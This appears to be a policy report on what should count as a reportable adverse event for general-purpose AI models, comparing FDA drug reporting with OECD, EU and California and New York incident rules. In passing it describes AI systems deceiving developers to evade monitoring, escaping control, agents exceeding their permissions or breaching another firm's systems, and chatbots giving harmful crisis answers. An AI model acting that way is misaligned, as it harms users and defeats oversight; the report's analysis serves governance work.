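# What counts as a reportable adverse event for general-purpose AI models

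## What is an adverse event report, and what is it for?

An adverse event report is a notice that something harmful has happened, or may have happened, involving a product already in use. A company usually sends it to a government agency, though doctors, workers and customers can often send one too. People in medicine call this "adverse event reporting", and people in transport or computer security call much the same practice "incident reporting". Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable AI models to report certain events to government.

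A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Unlike a drug, which comes with an approved use and a printed list of known side effects, it has no single approved use, so it is much less clear which problems involving it should be reported to a government.

### A report about a drug

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces drug reporting in the United States to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people after its maker sold it without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. Amendments in 1962 required companies to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about adverse reactions to drugs already on the market.

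The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, defines an adverse drug experience broadly, as any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes accidental or deliberate overdose, abuse, withdrawal and the drug's failure to work. The company's duty to report generally does not depend on whether it believes its drug caused the event, and under the rule a report is not an admission that it did.

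How soon a company must report an event depends on whether it is "serious" and "unexpected". An event is serious if it results in death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it could do so without medical intervention. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. A company must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning of it. It reports all other events periodically, quarterly for the first three years after the drug's approval and yearly after that.

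A single report can lead to new warnings about a drug, as happened with Veozah, a treatment for menopausal hot flashes. The label already mentioned raised liver values in blood tests. Then the FDA's database received a report of a patient who, within 40 days of starting the drug, had jaundice, dark urine and one liver enzyme at more than ten times its normal level. The patient's tests had been normal beforehand, the prescriber looked for other causes and found none, and the symptoms faded after the patient stopped taking the drug. FDA (2024) concluded that Veozah had caused the injury. The agency added a warning in September 2024 and a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that December. US pharmacies had dispensed the drug to an estimated 28,700 patients in May 2024 alone.

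One report was enough here largely because it included details that let a reviewer judge cause from a single case. The federal rule requires companies to state, among much else, whether the event subsided after the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient resumed it.

### What a reporting system has to settle

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out four choices in designing an adverse event reporting system: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Drug manufacturers, for example, must report to their regulator, the FDA, and patients and doctors may report to it voluntarily.

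People who work in aviation can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the regulator mostly cannot use those reports to punish anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). A similar system for railways largely failed, with only 23 of about 800 US railway companies taking part.

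Other authors divide the design differently. Gailmard and colleagues add deadlines, and penalties and protections for those who report; Wei and Heim also treat the system's purpose as a separate choice. This report is about the choice of events, which matters because nobody has to report an event that falls outside the definition, however good the form or the agency. Wei and Heim give an example from Kesari's research on US data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Complaints are only a rough measure of harm, but the change in wording seems to have changed what companies did.

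### The chain from developer to user

A pharmacy chain might offer its customers an AI assistant for questions about their prescriptions. The company that trained the underlying model is the **developer**. (If training took more than 10^26 computing operations, California and New York call the model a frontier model.) The pharmacy chain, which built the assistant on that model, is the **deployer**. A customer who has missed a dose and asks whether to take two tablets the next day is the **user**. In this example, the assistant wrongly says yes.

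In this example, the model's tendency to give wrong dosing advice is a **hazard**, a condition or capability that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. An **event** is something that happens at a particular time. If the customer mentions the advice to a pharmacist, who corrects it before she takes a dangerous dose, the event is a **near miss**, meaning that serious harm could have followed but did not. If she takes the two tablets and ends up in hospital, harm has occurred. An **adverse event** is any event that a given reporting system covers, usually because harm followed or could have.

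**Incident** is the least settled of these words. Wei and Heim use it for both harmful events and near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they disagree on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that harm result. The pharmacist's timely correction would therefore be an incident under the database's definition but not the OECD's. Legislators have mostly defined narrower terms instead, such as "critical safety incident" in California and New York and "serious incident" in the EU.

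A **reporting trigger** is the condition under which a rule requires someone to report an event. For the 15-day drug report, the trigger is that the event is both serious and unexpected. That trigger includes a **severity threshold**, the amount of harm an event must cause or threaten before the duty applies. If the threshold is hospital admission, the duty covers the customer who was admitted but not one who was sick at home overnight. A **signal** is a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or growing danger and deserves investigation. One bad answer from one pharmacy's assistant may be a fluke, but similar answers from a care-home scheduling tool and a general chatbot that run on the same model would be a signal.

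Nobody in the chain sees all of this. The developer may hold a record of the conversation, among millions of others, but will probably never learn that the customer went to hospital. The pharmacy may hear about the hospital stay but not about the care home. The customer may not know which model she was using. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every indicator of harm, and that automated monitoring does not close the gap. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies adapting a general-purpose model to a particular use can weaken its safety features or degrade its performance without meaning to, so a fault in a product may not have started with the developer.

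The chain is simpler for drugs. A packer or distributor that learns of a serious reaction can pass the report within five days to the company holding the drug's approval, which then reports to the FDA. The information reaches a firm that knows the product and has a fairly definite idea of what people take it for.

### Learning and response

An adverse event report can teach people about an unknown danger or prompt a quick response to a known one. Veozah was mainly a case of responding to a known danger. The allergy medicine cetirizine, best known as Zyrtec, is a better example of learning about a new one.

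The FDA approved the allergy medicine cetirizine in 1995. Between April 2017 and July 2023, the agency identified 209 reports of people who developed itching, often severe, after they stopped taking it or its close relative levocetirizine (FDA, 2025). Users submitted 87% of the reports. The median time on the medicine was 33 months, and the itching typically began two days after the last dose. Of the 93 people who reported restarting the medicine and then stopping again, 92 had the itching return. The agency does not know the mechanism, but it judged that the evidence supported a causal link and announced a new warning in May 2025.

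Hardly any of those reports would have justified action on its own. Americans bought more than 60 million packages of these medicines in 2022, and people itch for many reasons. Many of the reports were also fairly mild by regulatory standards. The FDA counted 48 cases of disability, three hospital stays and two cases of thoughts of suicide or self-harm. If those were all the serious outcomes, a system that accepted only serious events would have received about a quarter of the reports.

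A broad definition is therefore better for learning. Mild events, events with doubtful causes and accounts from ordinary users are all useful, because the people running the reporting system do not yet know what they are looking for. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), mainly argues that the most serious risks of advanced models often emerge only after release, so testing beforehand cannot find them all.

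Officials who use reports to decide whether to intervene immediately need only a few, but they need them early and clear enough to act on. The severity threshold need not be high, because by the time many people have been hurt, it may be too late for intervention to be useful. The decision depends on how much danger remains, and the number of past injuries is only a partial guide to that. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for example, proposes that companies write a "national security case" for each frontier system before public release. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case, even if no one was harmed, and the company would have to notify government within 24 hours.

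Some in the industry would use a separate channel for each purpose. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes continuous information sharing, meant for "collective learning and prevention", from formal incident reports to a government body. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, argues that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels, and that overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage companies from sharing them. The Forum represents companies that would be subject to mandatory reporting, which gives it a reason to prefer narrow requirements.

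The worry about discouragement has some independent support. Wei and Heim observe that systems rarely combine learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. This argument concerns punishment, so it does not show that learning and urgent response cannot share a system. Those two goals conflict when a single trigger has to serve both. The drug rule avoids this by setting a narrow trigger and a short deadline for events that may need action, and requiring a periodic report for the rest.

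### How the question reached AI law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill with a training cost threshold of $100 million. That month he also asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. The resulting California Report, published in June 2025, has a chapter on adverse event reporting.

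The chapter's main argument for reporting is that regulators cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong with a new technology. With a reporting system, they can ask for events that involve material harm to life, property or finances and use the reports to work out the sources of risk. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies which spot a fault early can fix it before it becomes expensive, and that pooled reports can reveal weaknesses common to several systems. They also argue that reporting costs less than other regulation because a company bears a cost only when an event occurs, and the agency can wait for reports instead of inspecting.

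The claim about cost has the weakest support. The same chapter cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports to the US cybersecurity agency will cost billions of dollars over ten years. It says the benefits probably far exceed this, but it bases that on estimates of what cyberattacks cost, which vary widely. It also notes that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. The California Report, the paper by Gailmard and colleagues and the Stanford brief are not three separate endorsements, because Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho wrote the brief and contributed to the other two.

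The first challenge the chapter names is defining which events people should report. The criteria have to be broad enough to cover dangers nobody foresaw, but specific enough to keep the reports usable. The chapter recommends starting with narrow criteria and revising them.

California's legislature took up the idea almost at once. A committee analysis for the State Assembly presented a new bill, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and the bill became law in September 2025 with a duty to report critical safety incidents. Bommasani and colleagues had argued for reporting mostly as a way to learn, but the emphasis then shifted slightly toward response. A later Assembly analysis described the aim of the reporting mechanism as ensuring that severe or high-risk events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", and the law sends the reports to the Governor's Office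 of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

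## What can an event be defined by when a model has no single intended use?

Product-safety rules usually start from what a product is for. A kitchen scale that reads 80 grams under a 100-gram weight has malfunctioned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released in September 2025, applies the same idea to AI. It describes a malfunction as any function of an AI system "not performing as intended", or a failure to reach the performance stated in the company's technical documentation, for the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

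The guidance is for companies that supply "high-risk" systems, a category in the EU's AI Act, and most of its cases involve software with a single purpose, such as reading medical images, scoring borrowers or sorting job applications. The definition suits such software fairly well but would not transfer easily to general-purpose models, which the Commission left out of this guidance. If a chatbot's purpose is to help with whatever its user asks, writing a dull speech would be a malfunction under the definition, but writing a competent plan for a fraud would not.

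Covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use still leaves the scope of reporting unclear for general-purpose models. The Commission wants to limit reports to harm that follows from either, leaving out "wrong, unexpected use". Little use of a credit-scoring tool is unexpected. But the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee nearly every kind of misuse in outline and hardly any of it in detail, so the limit could exclude almost nothing or almost everything, depending on how much detail a regulator thinks must be foreseeable.

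A deployer gives a model a purpose by building a specific product with it. A pharmacy chain's assistant is meant to answer questions about prescriptions, so if it tells a customer to double her dose, it has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. But that standard applies to the pharmacy's product. If the same model gives the same advice in a general chatbot, there is no stated purpose to judge it by. A rule for model developers therefore needs another way to define the event. The four main candidates are a departure from a specification, harm that has occurred, a harmful output, and an action beyond what anyone authorised.

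### Departure from a specification

A written specification could supply the standard that a general-purpose model lacks. Developers already publish two kinds of document that might serve as one.

A usage policy is the weaker candidate because it sets rules for users. A violation doesn't show whether the model helped when its developer meant it to refuse or behaved as its developer expected.

A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is closer to what is needed because it describes how the developer wants its models to act. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports making some of these goals more explicit, including that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. It also maintains more detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it calls taxonomies, and measures its models against them.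 On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model complied 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that a developer can count departures from its own standard.

This trigger can catch odd behaviour before anyone is hurt, including behaviour that no list of harms mentions. It misses harm from a model that did what its developer wanted. The company that would have to report departures also writes the standard, so it has an incentive to promise little. Standards also differ between companies and change over time. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

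If every undesirable response had to be reported, what counted as an event would depend a good deal on who rated the responses. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate model responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Narrow commitments are easier to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm. A transcript would be enough for anyone to check whether ChatGPT had kept to this, but not whether it had kept a promise to respond with care. A behaviour document can therefore serve as a specification where it makes specific, public commitments. The rest of it is too vague, and only the developer, with its logs and internal guides, could tell when a model had departed from it.

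### Realised harm

The simplest option is to define an event by whether it caused harm, regardless of the model's intended use. The main template for this approach is the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm. The definition of a serious AI incident has the same structure but requires more severe harm.

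| Harm to | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach |
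| Property, communities or the environment | Any harm | Serious harm |

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is wider than the usual meaning of "hazard" because it includes near misses, such as the dosing advice that the pharmacist corrected in time.

Under this definition, an incident can result from a system's use as well as its malfunction. Perset and Aranda specify that "use" includes use outside the system's intended purposes and misuse, whether deliberate or not. Identifying an incident therefore doesn't require a baseline of intended behavior. If a customer ends up in hospital after following the assistant's advice, that can count as an incident whether or not the model was working as intended. The definition also covers a broad range of harms. Psychological harm counts as harm to health and financial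 loss as harm to property, while hate speech and disinformation come under rights.

A harm-based trigger needs a rule on how closely the model must have contributed to the harm. Without one, it will cover many harms that only coincided with the model's use. OpenAI passed 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In any given week, a great many people in a group that size will fall ill, lose money or die, and some of them will have consulted a chatbot about it.

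A definition based on harm misses any danger that has not yet hurt someone, and any injury that nobody connects with a model. The people who see the harm are usually relatives, doctors or employers, who often do not see the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who before her death confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her mother knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed.

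Public monitoring has a similar gap. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor identifies cases from reputable news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The OECD planned to let others submit reports as well, but until it does, the monitor can record a harm only after a journalist has found it and linked it to AI.

### Harmful output

A developer that hosts its own model can see what the model produces. A trigger based on harmful output would let the developer report without waiting to hear of an injury, and would cover cases in which the user came to no harm. This works for material that is dangerous no matter who asks for it, but for much of what a general-purpose model produces, the danger depends on who is asking.

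A list of tall bridges in New York is harmless and mildly useful to a tourist who wants good views. The same list could be given to a user who writes that they have just lost their job and then asks which of the city's bridges exceed a certain height, but there the sentence about the job makes it dangerous. Researchers at Stanford put this second message to several models in a 2025 study, which Moen (2026) summarises in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review on an app maker's website. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested contacting a mental health professional and then named the bridges anyway.

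In that test, the warning sign was in the conversation, so a reviewer with the transcript could have spotted it. But a person in the same state of mind might leave that sentence out. Their transcript would then match that of someone who wrote the same words but was not in that state of mind, and a reviewer could not tell the two apart by reading the output.

A study by the research organisation RAND suggests how much falls into this middle ground. According to Moen, thirteen clinicians sorted 30 suicide-related questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to three models 100 times in late 2024. None of the models directly answered a question from the highest level, but they distinguished poorly between the lower levels. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the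 questions remain difficult to classify.

Refusing can do harm as well. ChatGPT mostly declined to give direct answers to questions about coping and treatment, even low-risk ones such as where to look for help online. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports newer research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. A filter that searches for dangerous text will not find this kind of omission. In another test that Moen cites, 23 of 29 chatbots offered an emergency number, but only five of those initially gave the right one for the user's location. Most of the chatbots assumed the user was American, and a number that works in the United States could be useless to someone in another country.

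An output trigger therefore catches clear cases early but leaves many others to judgement. Developers can observe outputs only while the model runs on their own systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for developers to observe incidents.

### Action beyond authorisation

Some models now act as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or access to a company's records. An agent's actions can be compared with what it was permitted to do, a baseline that conversation lacks. Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant read a customer's prescriptions but not alter them. If the assistant finds a way to cancel one, it has exceeded its permissions, even if the prescription was out of date and the customer is pleased. Nobody has to decide what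 the underlying model is for to identify the breach, because the deployer has set limits for this particular task.

This trigger covers events that the others cover poorly. The cancellation may cause no harm, and the assistant's replies may contain nothing that looks dangerous. Such events also leave fairly good evidence, since computer systems commonly log who opened or changed a record. The deployer usually holds those logs, but when an agent gets into someone else's system, its owner may notice first.

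Matias and Zhang describe such a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI ran a security evaluation without sufficient safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. OpenAI had authorised the test, but it could not authorise an intrusion into someone else's network. A definition of this kind must specify whose permission counts, and permission from the person who gave the agent its task cannot be enough.

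Permission is often vague as well. A customer who tells the assistant to "sort out my prescriptions" may or may not have agreed to a cancellation. Strict technical limits make it easy to tell what was permitted, but Matias and Zhang report that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 could operate in unconstrained environments, where the limits are mostly whatever the user had in mind.

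The larger omission is harm that somebody authorised. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A criminal who released such a worm would have instructed it to break into computers, so its actions would be authorised. The owners of the infected machines would not have consented, which is a further reason to count their permission too. A chatbot that only gives advice takes no action, so the case of the doubled dose would never qualify.

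Matias and Zhang argue that criteria for regulating AI should consider autonomy, deployment context and tool use, whereas New York's law relies on training resources. That seems right for this trigger, since whether a model has exceeded its authority depends on the tools and limits its deployer has given it. But that doesn't mean the trigger could replace the others. Tests for unauthorised actions by agents and for injuries would both do little to capture bad advice that someone catches in time.

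### What counts as one event

If a rule covers harmful outputs and a model tends to respond badly when users hint at suicidal thoughts, a developer could count every bad answer as an event, or every conversation, or every person affected. It could also count the tendency once, as a single flaw. Another possible unit is a campaign, since someone running a fraud may spread the work over many conversations and accounts, none of which looks alarming by itself.

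OpenAI's figures suggest how far apart these counts can be. In October 2025 the company estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rate. In December 2026 DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported more than 1.2 billion. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 1.35 million people a week in February and 1.8 million in December. The rate may well have changed, and the number of people is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that multiple accounts and devices can cause one person to be counted more than once.

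These 1.8 million people are in distress, but ChatGPT may have answered most of them well, so they can't all be counted as adverse events. The number of events depends on how often it answered badly, and OpenAI has published only a relative figure for this, an estimated 65% fall in responses that did not fully comply with its standard. If we assume, only to show the scale, that one person in a hundred received a harmful response, about 18,000 people a week would be affected. By comparison, the FDA based its warning about itching after cetirizine on 209 reports from more than six years. But if events are counted by flaw rather than by person affected, those 18,000 people make up one event.

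The reported rate also depends on whether a company counts people or messages. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages. Together, these percentages imply that an affected user sends, on average, one-fifth as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sends 50 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten that show possible signs of attachment. A company that wanted the problem to look small could accurately quote just the share of messages.

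Finding the relevant messages also involves error. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it compares the task to testing for a rare disease. It puts the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent at 0.05%, or 500 in every million. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would find 450 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If each flag triggered a report, more than two-thirds of the reports would be mistaken.

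What counts as one event matters more when a rule has a severity threshold. If a rule applies only to events that injure at least ten people, ten separate injuries caused by the same flaw could count as one event that meets the threshold or as ten events that do not. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows them to be counted as one event but does not require it.

For learning about dangers, an event is probably most usefully defined by the underlying flaw. Each report would give the number of people affected and be updated as more cases emerge. An agency would then receive one report about a model's bad responses to people in distress and could see that it concerned thousands of people. The difficulty is deciding whether two cases involve the same flaw. A faulty brake part can be identified by its part number, but two bad answers from a model may share a cause or only look alike, and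 the developer may not know which.

EU law already groups cases in a roughly similar way. The AI Act classes certain breaches of laws protecting individuals' interests as "widespread infringements". One branch of the definition applies when a single operator harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time, and the cases share features such as the same unlawful practice. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

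### Harms that have no date

Discrimination often produces no distinct events to count, unlike a flaw that sends people to hospital. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same model to screen job applicants, and each receives 100 applications from each of two equally qualified groups. The model passes 30% of one group and 27% of the other. A typical employer sees 30 successful applicants against 27, which could easily be chance. Across all the employers, 3,000 people have lost an interview. None of them can tell when it happened, because no individual rejection may look wrong, and the developer may not know who applied or who passed.

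Under the Commission's draft guidance, discrimination can be an incident, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. But the guidance would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights "on a large scale". This threshold sensibly avoids a report for every disputed rejection. It also means that somebody has to measure the pattern before anyone can report it, and in this example no single employer has enough data to do so.

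Emotional dependence is difficult for a different reason, which is that it can develop without a clear starting point. The itching that followed cetirizine typically began two days after the last dose, so patients could say when it started. Attachment to a chatbot can grow over months of conversations that are each unobjectionable. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, but this differs from healthy engagement only by degree. A lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every evening may be coping well in March and badly by September, with no particular day on which an incident occurred.

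Perset and Aranda anticipated some of this. Their definition includes a "circumstance" as well as an event, and they note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that harm can be prolonged. The Commission would count a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health if it impairs significant life activities. Slow harms can therefore fall within a definition, but they lack a point at which a duty to report would begin. A deadline of 15 days from learning of an incident is hard to apply when the incident is a 3-point gap in a hiring statistic or a gradual withdrawal from friends.

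Regular measurement fits these harms better. Each quarter, a developer could estimate how many users show signs of dependence, much as OpenAI did in October 2025, or test whether its model treats similar applicants differently. The drug rule requires periodic reports as well as 15-day ones, but the periodic reports still consist largely of individual cases. For dependence and discrimination, the company would have to report the rate, and a definition built only around events gives it no reason to calculate one.

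## What do current laws require developers to report?

Current laws require developers to report individual events. California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of event and differ mainly on how soon a developer must report and to whom. The EU's list of harms is much broader, but legislators wrote it before they added rules for general-purpose models, and part of its scope is still uncertain.

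### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
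2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third kinds apply only if someone has died or been injured, no matter how much other damage there is. The injury can be slight, and one broken wrist would be enough, because the wording here is "bodily injury", while other parts of the law specify "serious injury".

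SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights by itself, however dangerous the model is. The theft becomes reportable if, for example, someone uses the stolen copy to disable a hospital's equipment and a patient dies. But the developer would have to connect the death to the theft, and it cannot see what a copied model does on other people's machines.

The third kind is also hard to apply because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". If an agent ignored a command to stop and drove a warehouse vehicle into a worker, the incident would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether it would qualify if the agent hit the worker after misreading an ambiguous instruction and nobody had tried to stop it.

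Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. The model must deceive the frontier developer, so the definition excludes an agent that lies to a pharmacy chain about a cancelled prescription. The deception must also serve to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out this behaviour, so it does not apply if a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its programming skill.

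The last condition is the hardest to judge. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase in catastrophic risk. It could be the previous model, the developer's last estimate or the same model without the deception. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also covers California, argues that developers cannot make this judgement with confidence. The developer makes it alone and would find it awkward to conclude that its own model has become more dangerous, so the uncertainty probably leads to fewer reports.

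### What makes a risk catastrophic

The second and fourth kinds both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

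- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. The second is risk from lawful activity by the federal government. The third is risk from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The law also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as a property loss, but it does count losses of other intangible property, so the theft of digital currency could qualify.

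An event has to meet all of these conditions, which rules out a good deal of serious harm. If the same frontier model, running in several pharmacies' assistants, told 60 people to double their doses and they all ended up in hospital, there would be more than 50 serious injuries, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or evaded control. The injuries also may not count as a single incident. Similarly, if a criminal directed a model through each step of a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, the attack would not fit the second item on the list, because the criminal's direction would be human oversight.

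SB 53 also limits catastrophic risk to foreseeable risks involving three listed kinds of conduct, although Bommasani and colleagues had recommended reporting as a way to find unforeseen dangers. A surprising failure could still be reportable as a loss of control that injures someone, but otherwise the definition covers dangers legislators already had in mind.

The law is also slightly unclear about how much harm the second kind of incident requires. LawAI takes it to cover only events that actually reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. This reading seems more natural because the numbers are part of the definition of the risk, though one could argue that the risk of a mass-casualty attack materialises when the attack takes place, even if it kills 12 people. LawAI goes a little too far in saying that three of the four kinds require physical harm, because an agent that stole $1.2 billion without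 human oversight would meet the second definition even if nobody was hurt.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has another, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers foundation models of any size and includes unauthorised access to weights that leads to property damage. This definition does not widen the duty to report, because the chapter uses it only to identify which employees are protected from retaliation, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents.

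### Reporting to California

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Drug companies also have 15 days, but they must report even if they don't think the drug was responsible. SB 53 includes cause in its definition of a critical safety incident, with phrases such as "results in" and "causing". A developer that knows about a death but doesn't yet know whether its model caused it could therefore say that it has not discovered a critical safety incident.

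If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, if terrorists have stolen a model's weights and are about to use them, the theft does not meet the definition until it results in an injury, even though people are in imminent danger. The 24-hour rule can apply before anyone is hurt only if the model has deceived its developer in the way described above or has already caused catastrophic property damage.

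The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller general-purpose models.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs them and developers to the same confidential portal. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Public reporting is likely to be more useful to a company's employees and outside security researchers than to the people an incident harms, because Cal OES asks on the form why the incident qualifies. A doctor may know that a patient followed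 a chatbot's advice, but will rarely know how much computing power went into training the model or whether its developer had lost control of it.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but only large developers, defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates, face a penalty for not reporting. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue.

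Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to the periodic reports that drug companies file. Through them, the agency can learn about risks before an event occurs, but only for models in use inside the company. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the agency learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

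Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual summary with anonymised and aggregated information. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

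### The same events on a shorter deadline

New York has adopted California's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of critical safety incident, the numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk and the three exclusions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). In New York, as in California, theft of weights is reportable only if somebody is hurt. An earlier version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also covered theft of weights and critical failures of controls that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt.

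The two states differ most in their reporting deadlines. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. The final amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, kept both provisions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

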